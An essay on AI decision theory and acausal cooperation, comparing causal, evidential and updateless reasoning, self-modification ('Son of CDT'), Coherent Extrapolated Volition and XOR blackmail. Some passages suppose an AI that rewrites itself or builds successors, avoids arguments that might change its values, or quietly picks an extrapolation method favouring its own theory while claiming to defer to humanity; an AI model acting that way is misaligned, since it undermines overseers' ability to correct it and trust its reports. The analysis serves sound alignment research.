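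Christiano also describes how to set up such an AI. The obvious instruction is to choose the action with the best expected consequences, where "best" means what the user would judge best after long reflection. But this instruction already needs a decision theory, because someone has to say which things count as consequences of an action. A follower of EDT would include the distant AI's cooperation and a follower of CDT would not. Christiano's alternative is to have the user's reflection judge actions directly. The AI then looks for the action that the user would rate highest after reflecting, and the right decision theory becomes one more thing that the AI is unsure about and can investigate. (The reflection in this definition is an idealized human's, but the AI does the work of finding out where it leads.)

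In the earlier game, an AI can give up one unit of resources to bring a distant civilization two. If the distant AI is 80% likely to do whatever ours does, then according to EDT, giving is worth 0.6 and keeping is worth 0.4, so giving is better by 0.2. According to CDT, giving is worse by 1. Let q be the AI's probability that reflection would endorse EDT and not CDT. If the two theories' values are in the same units, the AI should give when 0.2q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above about 83%. The threshold falls when many civilizations are involved, for the same reason that the Wager works. Either way, the AI can act on its best guess and change its decision as q changes.

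Christiano sees a weak point in this argument, which is that a very capable AI probably won't work by listing its possible actions and rating each one. It also has to decide what to think about, for example, and its parts may work well together only because they all serve the goal of bringing about good outcomes. If so, a designer may not be able to replace that goal with a rating of actions. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory today, though a weaker one than people often assume.

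### An unsettled subject

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai, who invented UDT, is unsure whether it is on the right track at all, and thinks its main achievement may have been to expose problems that few people had noticed. As far as he knows, nobody has found a definitive solution to any problem on his list, and most are wide open. One of these problems is how people should reason about correlations. UDT assumes that an agent knows its own source code, so whether its choice matches another agent's is a mathematical question, but people don't know their own source code. An AI might do better on this problem, since it could at least in principle inspect its code.

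The field is also still producing new theories. Oesterheld lists seven newer alternatives to the standard versions of CDT and EDT, most of them proposed by philosophers and AI researchers after 2005. A designer who had built the best available theory into an AI in 2005 would have excluded most of the candidates people now discuss.

In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Dai doubts that humans will settle decision theory definitively in the foreseeable future. Dai concludes that any AI that might become superintelligent must be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. Dai compares the problem to factoring a large number, where it is much easier to look for a good algorithm than to look for the factors by hand. For decision theory, the counterpart of the algorithm is metaphilosophy, an understanding of how to do philosophy well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith,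 in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, also stresses that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

Yudkowsky was skeptical of this kind of delegation in 2012. He argued that a philosophical problem is hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because it requires a well-defined calculation too long for a human mind. People who can't solve the problem therefore have little reason to trust that their AI's procedure will. He compared the idea to announcing a program that needs a thousand years of computing time to solve the problem of free will.

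Dai's later argument is a partial answer. He guesses that correct metaphilosophy has a larger "basin of attraction" than correct decision theory, meaning that more starting points lead to it through self-correction. People's natural way of doing philosophy is plausibly inside the basin for metaphilosophy, though their natural way of making decisions doesn't seem to be inside the one for decision theory. If he is right, an AI that began with roughly human philosophical habits could start out wrong about a lot and still improve.

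Others are cautiously hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written for the research group Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers success reasonably likely but not guaranteed. The main difficulty is that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions, so it is harder to see how an AI would come to know them. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discuss whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, the AI that has to settle decision theory may be superhuman at almost everything except philosophy.

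Decision theory is especially hard to verify, because no experiment can test it. Suppose a woman cooperates with her exact copy and both end up richer. A follower of EDT will say that cooperating worked. As Oesterheld notes, a follower of CDT will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so she would have been richer still if she had defected. Both can correctly predict the result of what she does, and they disagree only about what would have happened if she had acted differently. An AI with the wrong theory therefore can't count on experience to reveal the mistake.

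### What a causal reasoner would change about itself

A capable AI could still notice that agents who decide in certain ways end up richer, and rewrite itself to be more like them. An AI that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) would correct itself in this way, but only partly.

Suppose such an AI learns at 7:00 that it will face Newcomb's problem at noon. It can rewrite its own code immediately. The predictor is right 99% of the time and bases his forecast on a scan of the AI.

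If the predictor is going to scan the AI at 8:00, the AI can causally affect his forecast by rewriting itself before then. It can expect $990,000 if it becomes a one-boxer and $11,000 if it stays as it is, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the rewrite.

If the predictor scanned the AI at 6:00, the AI can no longer affect what he found. By CDT's reasoning, becoming a one-boxer would cost it $1,000 for nothing, so it remains a two-boxer. He almost certainly foresaw this and left the box empty, and the AI gets $11,000 on average.

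An AI that might meet either predictor will write code that distinguishes between them. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the resulting agent, which one-boxes if the predictor examined it after its creation, but two-boxes if the predictor examined its parent and worked out what the parent would build. If the new agent builds further agents, they will all use the moment of its creation as the cutoff.

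An AI that follows CDT would keep the exception for earlier scans even if it understood all this and knew that the earlier predictor probably foresaw the rewrite. To drop the exception for that reason, it would have to treat its choice at 7:00 as evidence about a scan at 6:00, which an agent following CDT doesn't do.

In Oesterheld's version with copies, a woman learns that tomorrow she will play the twenty-person donation game, for a thousand times the usual payoffs, against nineteen atom-for-atom copies of herself that will be made tonight. She also receives a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. If she follows CDT and cares only about her own money, she should use the book today to commit to cooperating, because her copies will inherit the commitment and she will get $38,000 instead of $5,000. If the copies had been made last night, though, hypnotizing herself would change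 only her own choice and cost her $5,000.

A distant civilization is like the copies made last night, except that starting earlier would not have helped. If the distant AI cooperates with probability p, our AI expects a payoff of 2p − 1 if it rewrites itself to cooperate and 2p if it doesn't. CDT uses the same p in both cases, so rewriting always looks like a loss of 1. A distant AI that also started with CDT may be doing the same calculation. Both would gain if both rewrote themselves, but neither does, because neither treats its own decision as evidence about the other's.

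| | Can the rewrite affect the other party? | What the AI does afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor scans at 8:00 | Yes | Takes one box |
| Predictor scanned at 6:00 | No | Takes both boxes |
| Distant civilization | No | Keeps its resources |

Yudkowsky thinks this leftover flaw would also hurt a CDT agent's descendants when they bargain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player is an AI that follows a theory like FDT, has worked out how CDT agents behave, and refuses any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent takes this policy as given and offers $9.99, since a cent is better than nothing. It could build a successor that never offers more than $5, but it expects the other AI to refuse $5 from the successor too. It therefore sees no point in doing so, and builds a successor that is just as easy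 to exploit.

One reply is that the first superintelligence could prevent any such rival from arising, so it would not need a better decision theory to handle threats on Earth. But preventing rivals would not help it cooperate with civilizations beyond its reach.

### Why evidential reasoners stay evidential

An AI that follows EDT also has reason to keep the part of its theory that favors cooperating with distant AIs. Suppose it considers becoming a CDT agent, which would let it keep its resources. Distant AIs that resemble it would then probably do the same, so switching would be evidence of a worse outcome. Using the earlier 80% figure, it expects 0.6 if it remains a cooperator and 0.4 if it switches, so it remains a cooperator.

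Two AIs with the same intelligence and values but different decision theories could reflect on how to improve themselves and never agree on a theory, because each would judge the alternatives by the one it already had. This is the worry about lock-in behind the Manifund proposal. In this respect, a decision theory may be more like a value than a belief about the world. Someone can correct a mistaken belief about the boiling point of water by boiling some, but a CDT agent can't learn from any measurement that it should have cared about what its choices reveal.

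In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski studies which properties of an agent persist, or "tile", when the agent can change itself. He is interested in them because good initial properties aren't enough if an AI later has a motive to remove them, and he sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. Flaws can tile too, which can be a problem for a designer who hopes that reflection will correct a mistake.

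A CDT agent becomes Son of CDT, and an EDT agent has a reason to change how it responds to new information. But the two still disagree about whether to help a civilization that neither can affect.

### Changing one's mind without rewriting oneself

All of this assumes that an AI would choose a decision theory the way it chooses a box in Newcomb's problem, by asking what it stands to gain. People don't usually form their views like that. A student who reads about the problem and becomes a one-boxer does so because she finds an argument convincing, not because she has calculated that changing her mind would benefit her. People who accept EDT had never heard of it as children, and nobody thinks self-modification was the only way they could have come to accept it.

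An AI might be open to argument in the same way. Today's language models learn from texts that defend several decision theories, and nothing forces a model to apply any one of them consistently. A model that came to think CDT was mistaken could stop relying on it. Most people who expect an AI to work out decision theory for itself probably have this possibility in mind, and the argument about Son of CDT doesn't refute it.

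But it does suggest that reflection could fail because an AI chooses not to reflect. A CDT agent might foresee that reading certain arguments would turn it into an agent that spends resources on aliens. By its present standards that is a pure loss, so it has a reason not to read them. It will keep reading only if it thinks CDT could be wrong and cares about finding out. Designers can't assume that every capable AI will have this attitude.

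An AI might also read the arguments and fail to see why they are convincing. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai considers a mind that can't see a philosophical error that seems obvious to us, and asks how we could tell that such a mind is defective. Perhaps what we count as good reasoning depends on peculiarities of the human mind. That seems less likely for decision theory than for ethics, where Dai finds objective truth either missing or much harder to find. But if it were true of decision theory, an AI unlike us could reflect carefully and reach a conclusion that we would reject, and neither side could show the other its mistake.

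Dai worries that bad philosophy could lead an AI to make subtler mistakes in decision theory than settling on CDT. For instance, an AI might spend too long simulating another agent before deciding how to deal with it. The other agent would then have an incentive to commit early to accepting only a lopsided deal, knowing that the AI would find out and have to respond, which would leave the AI worse off for having thought longer before acting.

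### What an AI can lose by learning

Thinking longer can also remove an AI's reason to cooperate because, as Oesterheld writes, "lack of knowledge is evidential power." In the donation game, the postal worker removed the players' reason to cooperate by telling them what the others would choose.

A distant civilization can't send such a report, but a superintelligent AI might not need one. From physics, biology and the theory of intelligent agents, it might work out what AIs in other places usually do. The table shows how this would affect its choice in the game from before. (The 80% is the earlier figure, and the other percentages are made up for illustration.)

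| What the AI has learned | Chance that the other gives, if it gives / if it keeps | Expected from giving | Expected from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% / 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Others nearly always give | 99% / 97% | 0.98 | 1.94 |
| Others nearly always keep | 3% / 1% | −0.94 | 0.02 |

After its research, the AI keeps its resources whichever answer it finds, even if the news is good. Oesterheld makes the same point about players who hear that everyone else has cooperated. If distant AIs do similar research, they will keep their resources too. Everyone then gets 0, although each could have had 1 if they had all cooperated before doing the research.

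Leaving acausal cooperation to reflection has a drawback. An AI that spends a century thinking before it acts will learn a great deal. It may conclude that EDT was right all along but that, given what it has learned, EDT no longer recommends cooperating.

An updateless agent avoids the problem. Before it learned anything, a policy of giving no matter what it found out was worth 0.6 and a policy of keeping was worth 0.4, so it gives, even once it knows what the others do. It can still act on new information. In Oesterheld's example, a person who bites into a foul-tasting apple throws it away, and an updateless agent does too, because "throw it away if it tastes foul" was the best policy before the first bite. Usually the best policy leads to the same action that would be best given the new information.

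An EDT agent can reason its way to becoming updateless if it does so early enough. While it is still ignorant, committing to cooperate whatever it later learns is evidence that similar agents will cooperate too, so EDT recommends the commitment. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes the same pattern in counterfactual mugging, where followers of both CDT and EDT would agree beforehand to pay but refuse once asked. A follower of CDT would agree only if the predictor will base his forecast on a later version of the agent. This kind of inconsistency gives an AI an incentive to modify itself, which the article warns is inherently risky.

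When an EDT agent makes itself updateless, the commitment covers only what it learns afterward. As with Son of CDT, what it already knew still counts. This could matter a great deal for an AI, because it comes out of training already knowing much of what humans know. That leaves open whether it should act as if it had never learned some of it. Oesterheld thinks an agent that had reasoned correctly all along would need no explicit commitment. He mentions other arguments for updatelessness that don't rely on committing in advance, but finds them more complicated and not well established.

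Committing early is also risky, because an agent that binds itself to what it would have wanted at the start is limited to the ideas it had then. It might later discover a kind of agent it hadn't considered, or realize that its way of assigning probabilities was confused. Some researchers therefore favor "open-minded" updatelessness, which means the agent keeps its commitment if it merely learns that the bargain has turned out badly for it, but revises its plan if it discovers new possibilities or better standards for judging plans. It is still unclear how to define this distinction precisely.

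### Fixing only the conditions of reflection

Designers who accept these points could take an intermediate approach and choose the conditions under which the AI settles on a decision theory, rather than choosing the theory themselves.

Designers would first need to stop the AI from settling the question by accident. While it was reflecting, it would have to treat its current decision theory as provisional and avoid rewriting itself or building successors in ways it couldn't undo. It could also avoid any action that makes sense only under a decision theory that people might reject on reflection, and help people work out their own views in the meantime. It would still need protection from anyone who could predict and exploit it. In the discussion of *On the purposes of decision theory research*, a critic imagines an AI that is exploitable now but will have fixed the flaw within a hundred years.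 That delay is acceptable if nobody exploits the AI before then.

The AI would also need some standard of good philosophical reasoning. Dai distinguishes two ways to supply one. A "black-box" design uses the minds of human philosophers to help solve philosophical problems, so its builders don't have to understand how philosophy is done. A "white-box" design has the method written into it as an algorithm, which requires its builders to understand philosophy far better than anyone does now. Dai also imagines intermediate designs, in which an AI learns from human philosophers based on a partial understanding of philosophy.

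Training could undermine any of these. In an interview about whether to hand such questions to AI, Forethought considers how selecting against moral reasoning that looks "weird" to humans could lock in something mediocre. An obligation to help unobservable aliens looks very weird. If raters mark down every argument for that obligation, the AI will learn to avoid such arguments whether or not they are good.

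Judging the result would also be hard, since humans would have to recognize superhuman philosophy, a problem the same interview discusses. Designers could start several AIs with different decision theories, let them reflect separately, and see whether they end up agreeing. Agreement would be some evidence that the starting point hadn't decided the outcome, though AIs trained on the same texts could share the same errors. If the AIs kept disagreeing, the designers would at least know they still had a choice to make.

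The conditions under which an AI reflects aren't neutral either. An AI told to judge decision theories by how well their followers do in Newcomb's problem will lean toward EDT or FDT, because one-boxers end up with more money, while an AI told to judge each act by the difference it makes will lean toward CDT. Designers can try to leave both standards open to challenge, but the AI must begin with some idea of what counts as a good argument.

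Timing is the most awkward condition to set. Designers who forbid every commitment until the AI has finished reflecting also forbid the early one that an updateless agent would make. They could allow a single conditional commitment, under which the AI will cooperate, whatever it has learned since, if it concludes that cooperating was the best policy given what it knew at the start. If it ended up accepting CDT, the commitment wouldn't require it to cooperate with distant civilizations. An AI that ended up accepting EDT couldn't use what it had learned since as a reason not to cooperate. The AI would need a reliable record of what it knew at the start. An AI that began with CDT would also see nothing to gain from making the commitment, so its designers would have to build it in.

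## The case for deferring to what humans would want on reflection

An AI that reflects for itself might reach a conclusion that people would reject however long they thought about it. Designers could avoid this by having the AI work out what people would conclude on reflection and act on that. The best-known version of this idea is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes what a superintelligent AI should aim for, not how to build one.

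Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew better.

Acausal cooperation is a harder case than the boxes because most people have no opinion about it to correct. It is closer to another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which someone asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. By then he might have rejected so many of his old beliefs that today's Fred wouldn't recognize him.

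### Whose wishes count, and how the AI idealizes them

Yudkowsky would start from the wishes of everyone now alive and give the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. Chimpanzees would have no say at first, but the extrapolated majority could decide to include them in a later round. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the proposal and lists other candidates for inclusion, among them the dead, people not yet born, digital minds and extraterrestrials. He considers starting with the adults alive when the AI comes into existence and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whether to add anyone else.

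The AI would model people's minds and ask what they would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, which for Yudkowsky also covers thinking longer and more intelligently.
- They were more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The AI would leave out the wish to kill Steve.
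- They had grown up farther together. The AI would model people learning from one another, and not what each would come to think alone in a padded cell.

People's wishes also govern how the AI extrapolates them. If someone wouldn't want one of their desires to count, the AI ignores it. If humanity would prefer a different method of extrapolation, the AI adopts it, and if humanity would prefer no extrapolation at all, the AI shuts down.

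When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI acts only where there is strong enough agreement. It doesn't simply count votes, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people, after growing far beyond anything we can understand, would attach enormous value to cheesecake. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI doesn't guess. It leaves the question open, asks a programmer or shuts itself down. (Later in the essay Yudkowsky treats the rules about agreement as provisional, because strict ones could make a flawed first version hard to replace.)

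### Why a designer might defer

Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He couldn't persuade them to adopt his own values, but he could advise them to extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth, and he thinks he should take the same advice himself. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept humanity's extrapolated volition as the standard, because each expects better-informed people to agree with him or her.

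Decision theorists could make the same agreement. Neither a designer who accepts EDT nor a colleague who accepts CDT would want the other's theory built into an AI. Both could agree to let idealized humans decide, since each thinks the arguments favor her own side. The beliefs of a few programmers then wouldn't determine whether humanity spends resources on aliens or passes up the gains from cooperation.

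Because people might give an AI the wrong decision theory, Bostrom considers having it use the one we would have wanted after long thought. He thinks people have a better chance of writing down the right decision theory than the right values, but that the risk of error is still substantial, because researchers found many of the problems with today's leading theories only recently. He points out that the choice of theory might determine whether the AI is open to trade with, or extortion by, superintelligent civilizations that it only hypothesizes.

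He worries more about mistakes in an AI's decision theory than about mistakes in how it weighs evidence. Two AIs that start with moderately different assumptions about the world should come to agree as they learn more. But an AI with a bad enough decision theory may never see a reason to change it, or may see the reason too late. An AI that gives in to blackmail might do well to become one that refuses, but the change no longer helps once the AI has received a credible threat.

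Some critics reject the standard of what humans would want on reflection. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption that an idealized state reflects human values more accurately than people's present preferences do. This objection is weaker for acausal cooperation than for, say, religion, because few people have views about acausal cooperation that an AI could override. But people do have views about who should benefit from humanity's resources, and idealization could override those.

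### Three ways the extrapolation could come out

An AI that follows what humans would want on reflection gives no direct weight to what aliens want. Bostrom sees a danger in this for anyone left out, including animals and digital minds, because if the AI acts only on broad agreement, a selfish minority could block protections for them. But the people who are included can still want the AI to consider the interests of those who aren't. They might want this for aliens because they care about them, or because they accept EDT or UDT and find the case for acausal cooperation convincing.

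If nearly everyone would favor acausal cooperation on reflection, the AI cooperates. If the distant AI also defers to its makers, the correlation between the two AIs depends mainly on how similar the two populations' conclusions would be, and much less on the AIs' own decision theories.

Idealized cooperators would also have to decide which alien preferences to serve. Oesterheld asks how far cooperators should idealize one another's preferences, for instance by correcting for cognitive biases. People who want their own AI to act on their idealized preferences would presumably want distant AIs to do the same for them, which gives them a reason to idealize the aliens' preferences too.

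The condition that people "knew more" could spoil this outcome. If the AI extrapolates people who accept EDT and know how distant civilizations behave, their own choice will give them no new evidence about those civilizations, so they may tell the AI to keep its resources. People who accept UDT would still tell it to give. A designer could instead ask what people would want if they had heard every argument about decision theory but knew nothing about what distant civilizations had chosen. She would be making part of the decision for them, but they could still overrule her because their wishes also govern how the AI extrapolates.

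Alternatively, idealized humans might reject acausal cooperation because they accept causal decision theory, think the correlations are too weak, or care only about their own part of the universe. The AI would then keep its resources, which supporters of building cooperation in will see as an enormous loss. A defender of deferral can answer that building it in would have spent people's resources on something they would reject even after considering every argument.

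That answer assumes that the AI defers to humans about decision theory as well as values. An AI that took only its values from humans and reasoned by EDT might cooperate even if idealized humans would tell it not to, while one that reasoned by CDT would refuse even if they would tell it to cooperate. Christiano's proposal on Arbital avoids this mismatch because it has idealized humans rate the AI's actions, not just the outcomes. Bostrom suggests that idealized humans who knew that the AI had a flawed decision theory could compensate by adjusting the values they gave it. For example, if they favored cooperation but the AI followed CDT, they could make it care directly about what distant civilizations want.

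The third possibility is that people stay divided, as philosophers have been over Newcomb's problem for half a century. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and its target is many people pursuing different goals. Yudkowsky's AI would not hand over humanity's resources if people were divided over whether to do so. A follower of EDT would count this as a loss, because the AI's inaction is evidence that other divided civilizations are also doing nothing.

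Some cooperation might still be possible despite this disagreement. Giving resources away takes broad agreement, but ruling something out takes less, so people who disagreed about promoting alien art might still have the AI avoid whatever nearly every distant civilization would abhor. The AI might also divide humanity's resources among individuals to use as they liked, an outcome Bostrom thinks extrapolation could produce. Suppose 60% of people here give their shares to a distant civilization, 60% of people there do the same, and each unit given is worth two to those who receive it. If each civilization starts with 100 units, it gives up 60 and receives 60 that are worth 120 to it, so it ends up 60 ahead. It would have been 100 ahead if everyone had given.

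### The circularity

An AI already needs a decision theory to make decisions while it finds out what people would want on reflection. If that theory affects what it finds, the designers have still chosen the answer.

Most of the work of deferring to what humans would want on reflection shouldn't depend on an AI's decision theory, because what people would conclude after reflection is a factual question about them. Two AIs with the same evidence should give the same answer, even if one follows evidential decision theory and the other causal decision theory. Yudkowsky wants to define the question so that ordinary reasoning about evidence is enough to approximate the answer.

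The AI's decision theory could still matter when it chooses a method for predicting what humans would want. Yudkowsky would let it try a different order of steps if the first gave no coherent result. Suppose one defensible method predicts that people would favor cooperation and another predicts that they wouldn't. An AI that follows EDT might prefer the first, because choosing it is evidence that distant AIs also choose methods that favor cooperation. An AI that follows CDT wouldn't have this reason to prefer it. Both could sincerely claim to be deferring to humanity. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky would let the AI try only a few methods and look only for coherence, not for a result it likes.

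The AI could also influence the people whose reflection it is supposed to follow. If it advises living people while they think, they may adopt its habits of reasoning. If it only models them, it must still choose which arguments the modelled people hear and in what order. Someone who first hears that one-boxers get rich may reach a different view from someone who first hears the argument from dominance. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not argue with humanity or even display its reasoning, because people need to work out their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day consult their volition and learn that "the only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." This restriction would protect living people from the AI's influence, but the AI would still choose which arguments the modelled people hear.

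*Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, makes a broader objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. If an answer is correct only when humanity would want it, nobody can check an answer without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. The paper instead proposes insisting on a few things that almost any goal requires, such as accuracy, honesty and competence, and letting no extrapolated wish override them. People can already check an AI's accuracy against the world, but no experiment can test a decision theory.

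### Whether a modest start is enough

Yudkowsky accepts that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He thinks the first version of the procedure only needs to be good enough to find a better one. Designers could improve it over years, and it could correct obvious faults in itself before it tried to replace itself.

For decision theory, a modest start might mean an AI that can predict what people would conclude, keep its options open and avoid rewriting itself in the meantime. CDT and EDT agree about nearly all of that. Bostrom considers having the AI use a mixture of the theories it thinks might be right, weighted by their probabilities, though nobody knows how to do this in full generality. He also suggests a simpler interim theory that ignores esoteric considerations. An AI using it would not cooperate acausally until it had found a replacement theory. He calls it an open question whether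 such an interim theory could work.

Christiano adds that the idealized humans don't need to foresee every possible consequence of an action. Their judgment can guide the AI as long as they are as wise as the AI, because a consequence the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice.

People may also be a better starting point for reflection than an AI that already follows one theory consistently, because most people have mixed intuitions and are open to argument. Different starting points might still lead to different conclusions. Yudkowsky isn't troubled by this as long as people would be happy with any of those conclusions, but a follower of EDT would be troubled if one led to cooperation with distant civilizations and another didn't.

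*Superintelligence 25*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, records a disagreement about how much designers need to settle first. Christiano thinks decision theory can wait until after human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, has studied it as one of the problems it believes people can't safely delegate.

Human review could catch some errors. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But he wonders whether the past should have a veto over the future, since much of what Americans accept today would have horrified the Americans of 1800. Acausal cooperation would be especially hard to review because the judge would see resources going to alien purposes and nothing coming back. Any benefits would appear where nobody on Earth could observe them.

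### Critch's acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that much of what distant civilizations want may be familiar to humans. If he is right, an AI that follows human values would already do some of what those civilizations want, so it would lose less by deferring to humans who reject acausal cooperation.

Critch is responding to stories in which two civilizations bargain by simulating each other. For example, a civilization that cares about animal welfare makes beautiful paperclips for another, which looks after some animals in return. Critch thinks it would be more efficient for a civilization to work out what distant agents in general value, so that many of them would reward it. Civilizations could also agree on norms, and each could influence them, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade.

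None of this requires simulations, because agents can reason about one another instead. Critch's example is Payor's Lemma, a short result in the logic of provability. Let x mean "everyone keeps the norm" and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". Suppose everyone will keep the norm on one condition: there must be a proof that if x is provable, then x is true. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. It follows that everyone keeps it:

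1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well.
2. So anyone with a proof of x can turn it into a proof of "□x → x".
3. By the agents' condition, a proof of "□x → x" is enough to make x true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true. That is, □x → x.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are themselves a proof of "□x → x".
6. By the agents' condition again, x is true.

The agents' reasoning about one another therefore ends, whereas nested simulations might go on forever. But the same proof works for any norm toward which agents take this attitude, including a terrible one, so it doesn't show which norms distant agents would choose.

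Critch suggests they would choose norms about respecting boundaries. Boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders, and respecting one means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. "Get my consent before entering my home" seems more important to most people than "copy this season's fashions", and Critch thinks this is because the first concerns a boundary. By the same norm, on a cosmic scale, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He expects acausal considerations in general to push people slightly further toward values they already endorse, such as honesty, nonviolence and mercy.

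Critch also expects these norms to give civilizations time to discover them, since nearly everyone would want that time. In his work on the cosmic host, Bostrom similarly considers the possibility that distant powers care more about what a later, better-informed humanity does than about what we do now. They would then be content for us to leave most decisions to that later humanity, as long as it was willing to follow their norms.

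Even if Critch is right, following human values would not capture all the gains from cooperation. Many of the gains in Oesterheld's argument come from differences in values, and shared norms don't provide those gains. There is also little evidence about what distant agents would agree on. *What can we say about the cosmic host* says Bostrom's proposal relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what aliens and superintelligent AIs want and whether they think alike. Critch's argument needs similar assumptions. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety.

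One reader of Critch's post objected that powerful agents may have little reason to keep these norms. An agent that knew it was the strongest would gain little from a rule that protects weak agents from stronger ones. Probably no agent can be certain that it is the strongest, and the risk of punishment might restrain even very strong agents. But the reader saw no reason to expect these considerations to exactly cancel the effect of power.

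The objection matters for deferral because idealized humans would know that they had a superintelligence acting for them. Those who accepted UDT would keep the norms they would have chosen before they knew how strong they were. Those who accepted EDT might care about people like us elsewhere who live at the mercy of a stronger civilization. If that civilization reasoned similarly enough to them, their own restraint would be evidence that it was restrained too. Those who accepted CDT would have neither reason, and would respect a weaker civilization's boundaries only out of concern for it or fear of someone stronger.

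## The case against building it in

Some people oppose building any acausal cooperation into AI. The simplest reason is that they accept causal decision theory, and so believe that an AI wastes resources if it gives them to a distant civilization in the hope that the civilization is doing likewise. People who reject causal decision theory may also hesitate, because an AI that treats its choices as evidence about what others will do could be easier to extort and harder to oversee. If building such an AI turned out to be a mistake, it might be too late to correct it.

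### Dominance and average payoffs

In the earlier game, an AI can give resources to a distant civilization or keep them. Keeping them leaves it better off by 1 whatever the distant AI does, which is the argument from dominance again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea behind this argument is that deciding well means aiming at a good outcome, not at evidence of one.

Dominance reasoning isn't always sound. The Encyclopedia describes a student who decides not to study because the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying makes him more likely to pass. Everyone agrees that the reasoning fails when an act influences what the reasoning holds fixed. Followers of EDT think it also fails when the act is only evidence about what is held fixed, and followers of CDT deny this. Better evidence won't settle the matter. The philosopher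 Howard Sobel holds that even if Newcomb's predictor is certain to be right, a one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes.

The usual reply is that one-boxers end up richer on average, as even two-boxers can see. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price conclude from this that one-boxing is rational. By the same argument, AIs that give will do better on average than AIs that keep, as long as they mostly deal with AIs like themselves.

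Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that followers of EDT can't rely on average payoffs, because in some games they foreseeably earn less. In Weatherson's example, a player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, hears what she says and guesses heads or tails. Her payoffs are:

| Coin | She says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
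|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

On heads, she should say "up". On tails, a follower of EDT says "down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she said "up" on tails as well, the demon would have to guess at random, and she would average 34. But because she says "down" on tails, the demon can infer from her "up" on heads how the coin landed, and she gets only 40. She averages 42 overall. A player who follows one recent version of CDT says "up" both times and averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall.

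So average payoffs favor EDT in Newcomb's problem and a causal theory here. Weatherson leaves open whether theories like FDT can still use the argument. A player who chose her whole strategy before the coin toss would also say "up" both times, which suggests average payoffs are a better argument for choosing good policies than for EDT.

### Paying for good news

Someone who can predict an EDT agent can also get it to pay for good news. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced the standard example as Evidential Blackmail. It is now called XOR blackmail, where "XOR" means that exactly one of two things is true.

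An AI invests in the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who never lies, and who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the AI a letter asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these is true:

- there is no scandal, and the AI will pay when it gets the letter
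- there is a scandal, and the AI will refuse when it gets the letter

The letter explains all this without saying which is true. If it arrives, an AI that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. The AI therefore pays, but comparing the two policies shows that the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal.

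| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, AI loses $100 million | No letter, AI loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, AI loses nothing | Letter comes, AI loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

A CDT agent refuses to pay. After reading the letter, it uses the same probability of a scandal to evaluate both acts, so paying just costs it another $100 million. An FDT agent also refuses, but its reason is that it compares the results of its decision procedure's two possible outputs. The output affects in which cases the letter comes but not whether there is a scandal, so the agent compares an expected loss of $100.2 million from paying with $0.6 million from refusing.

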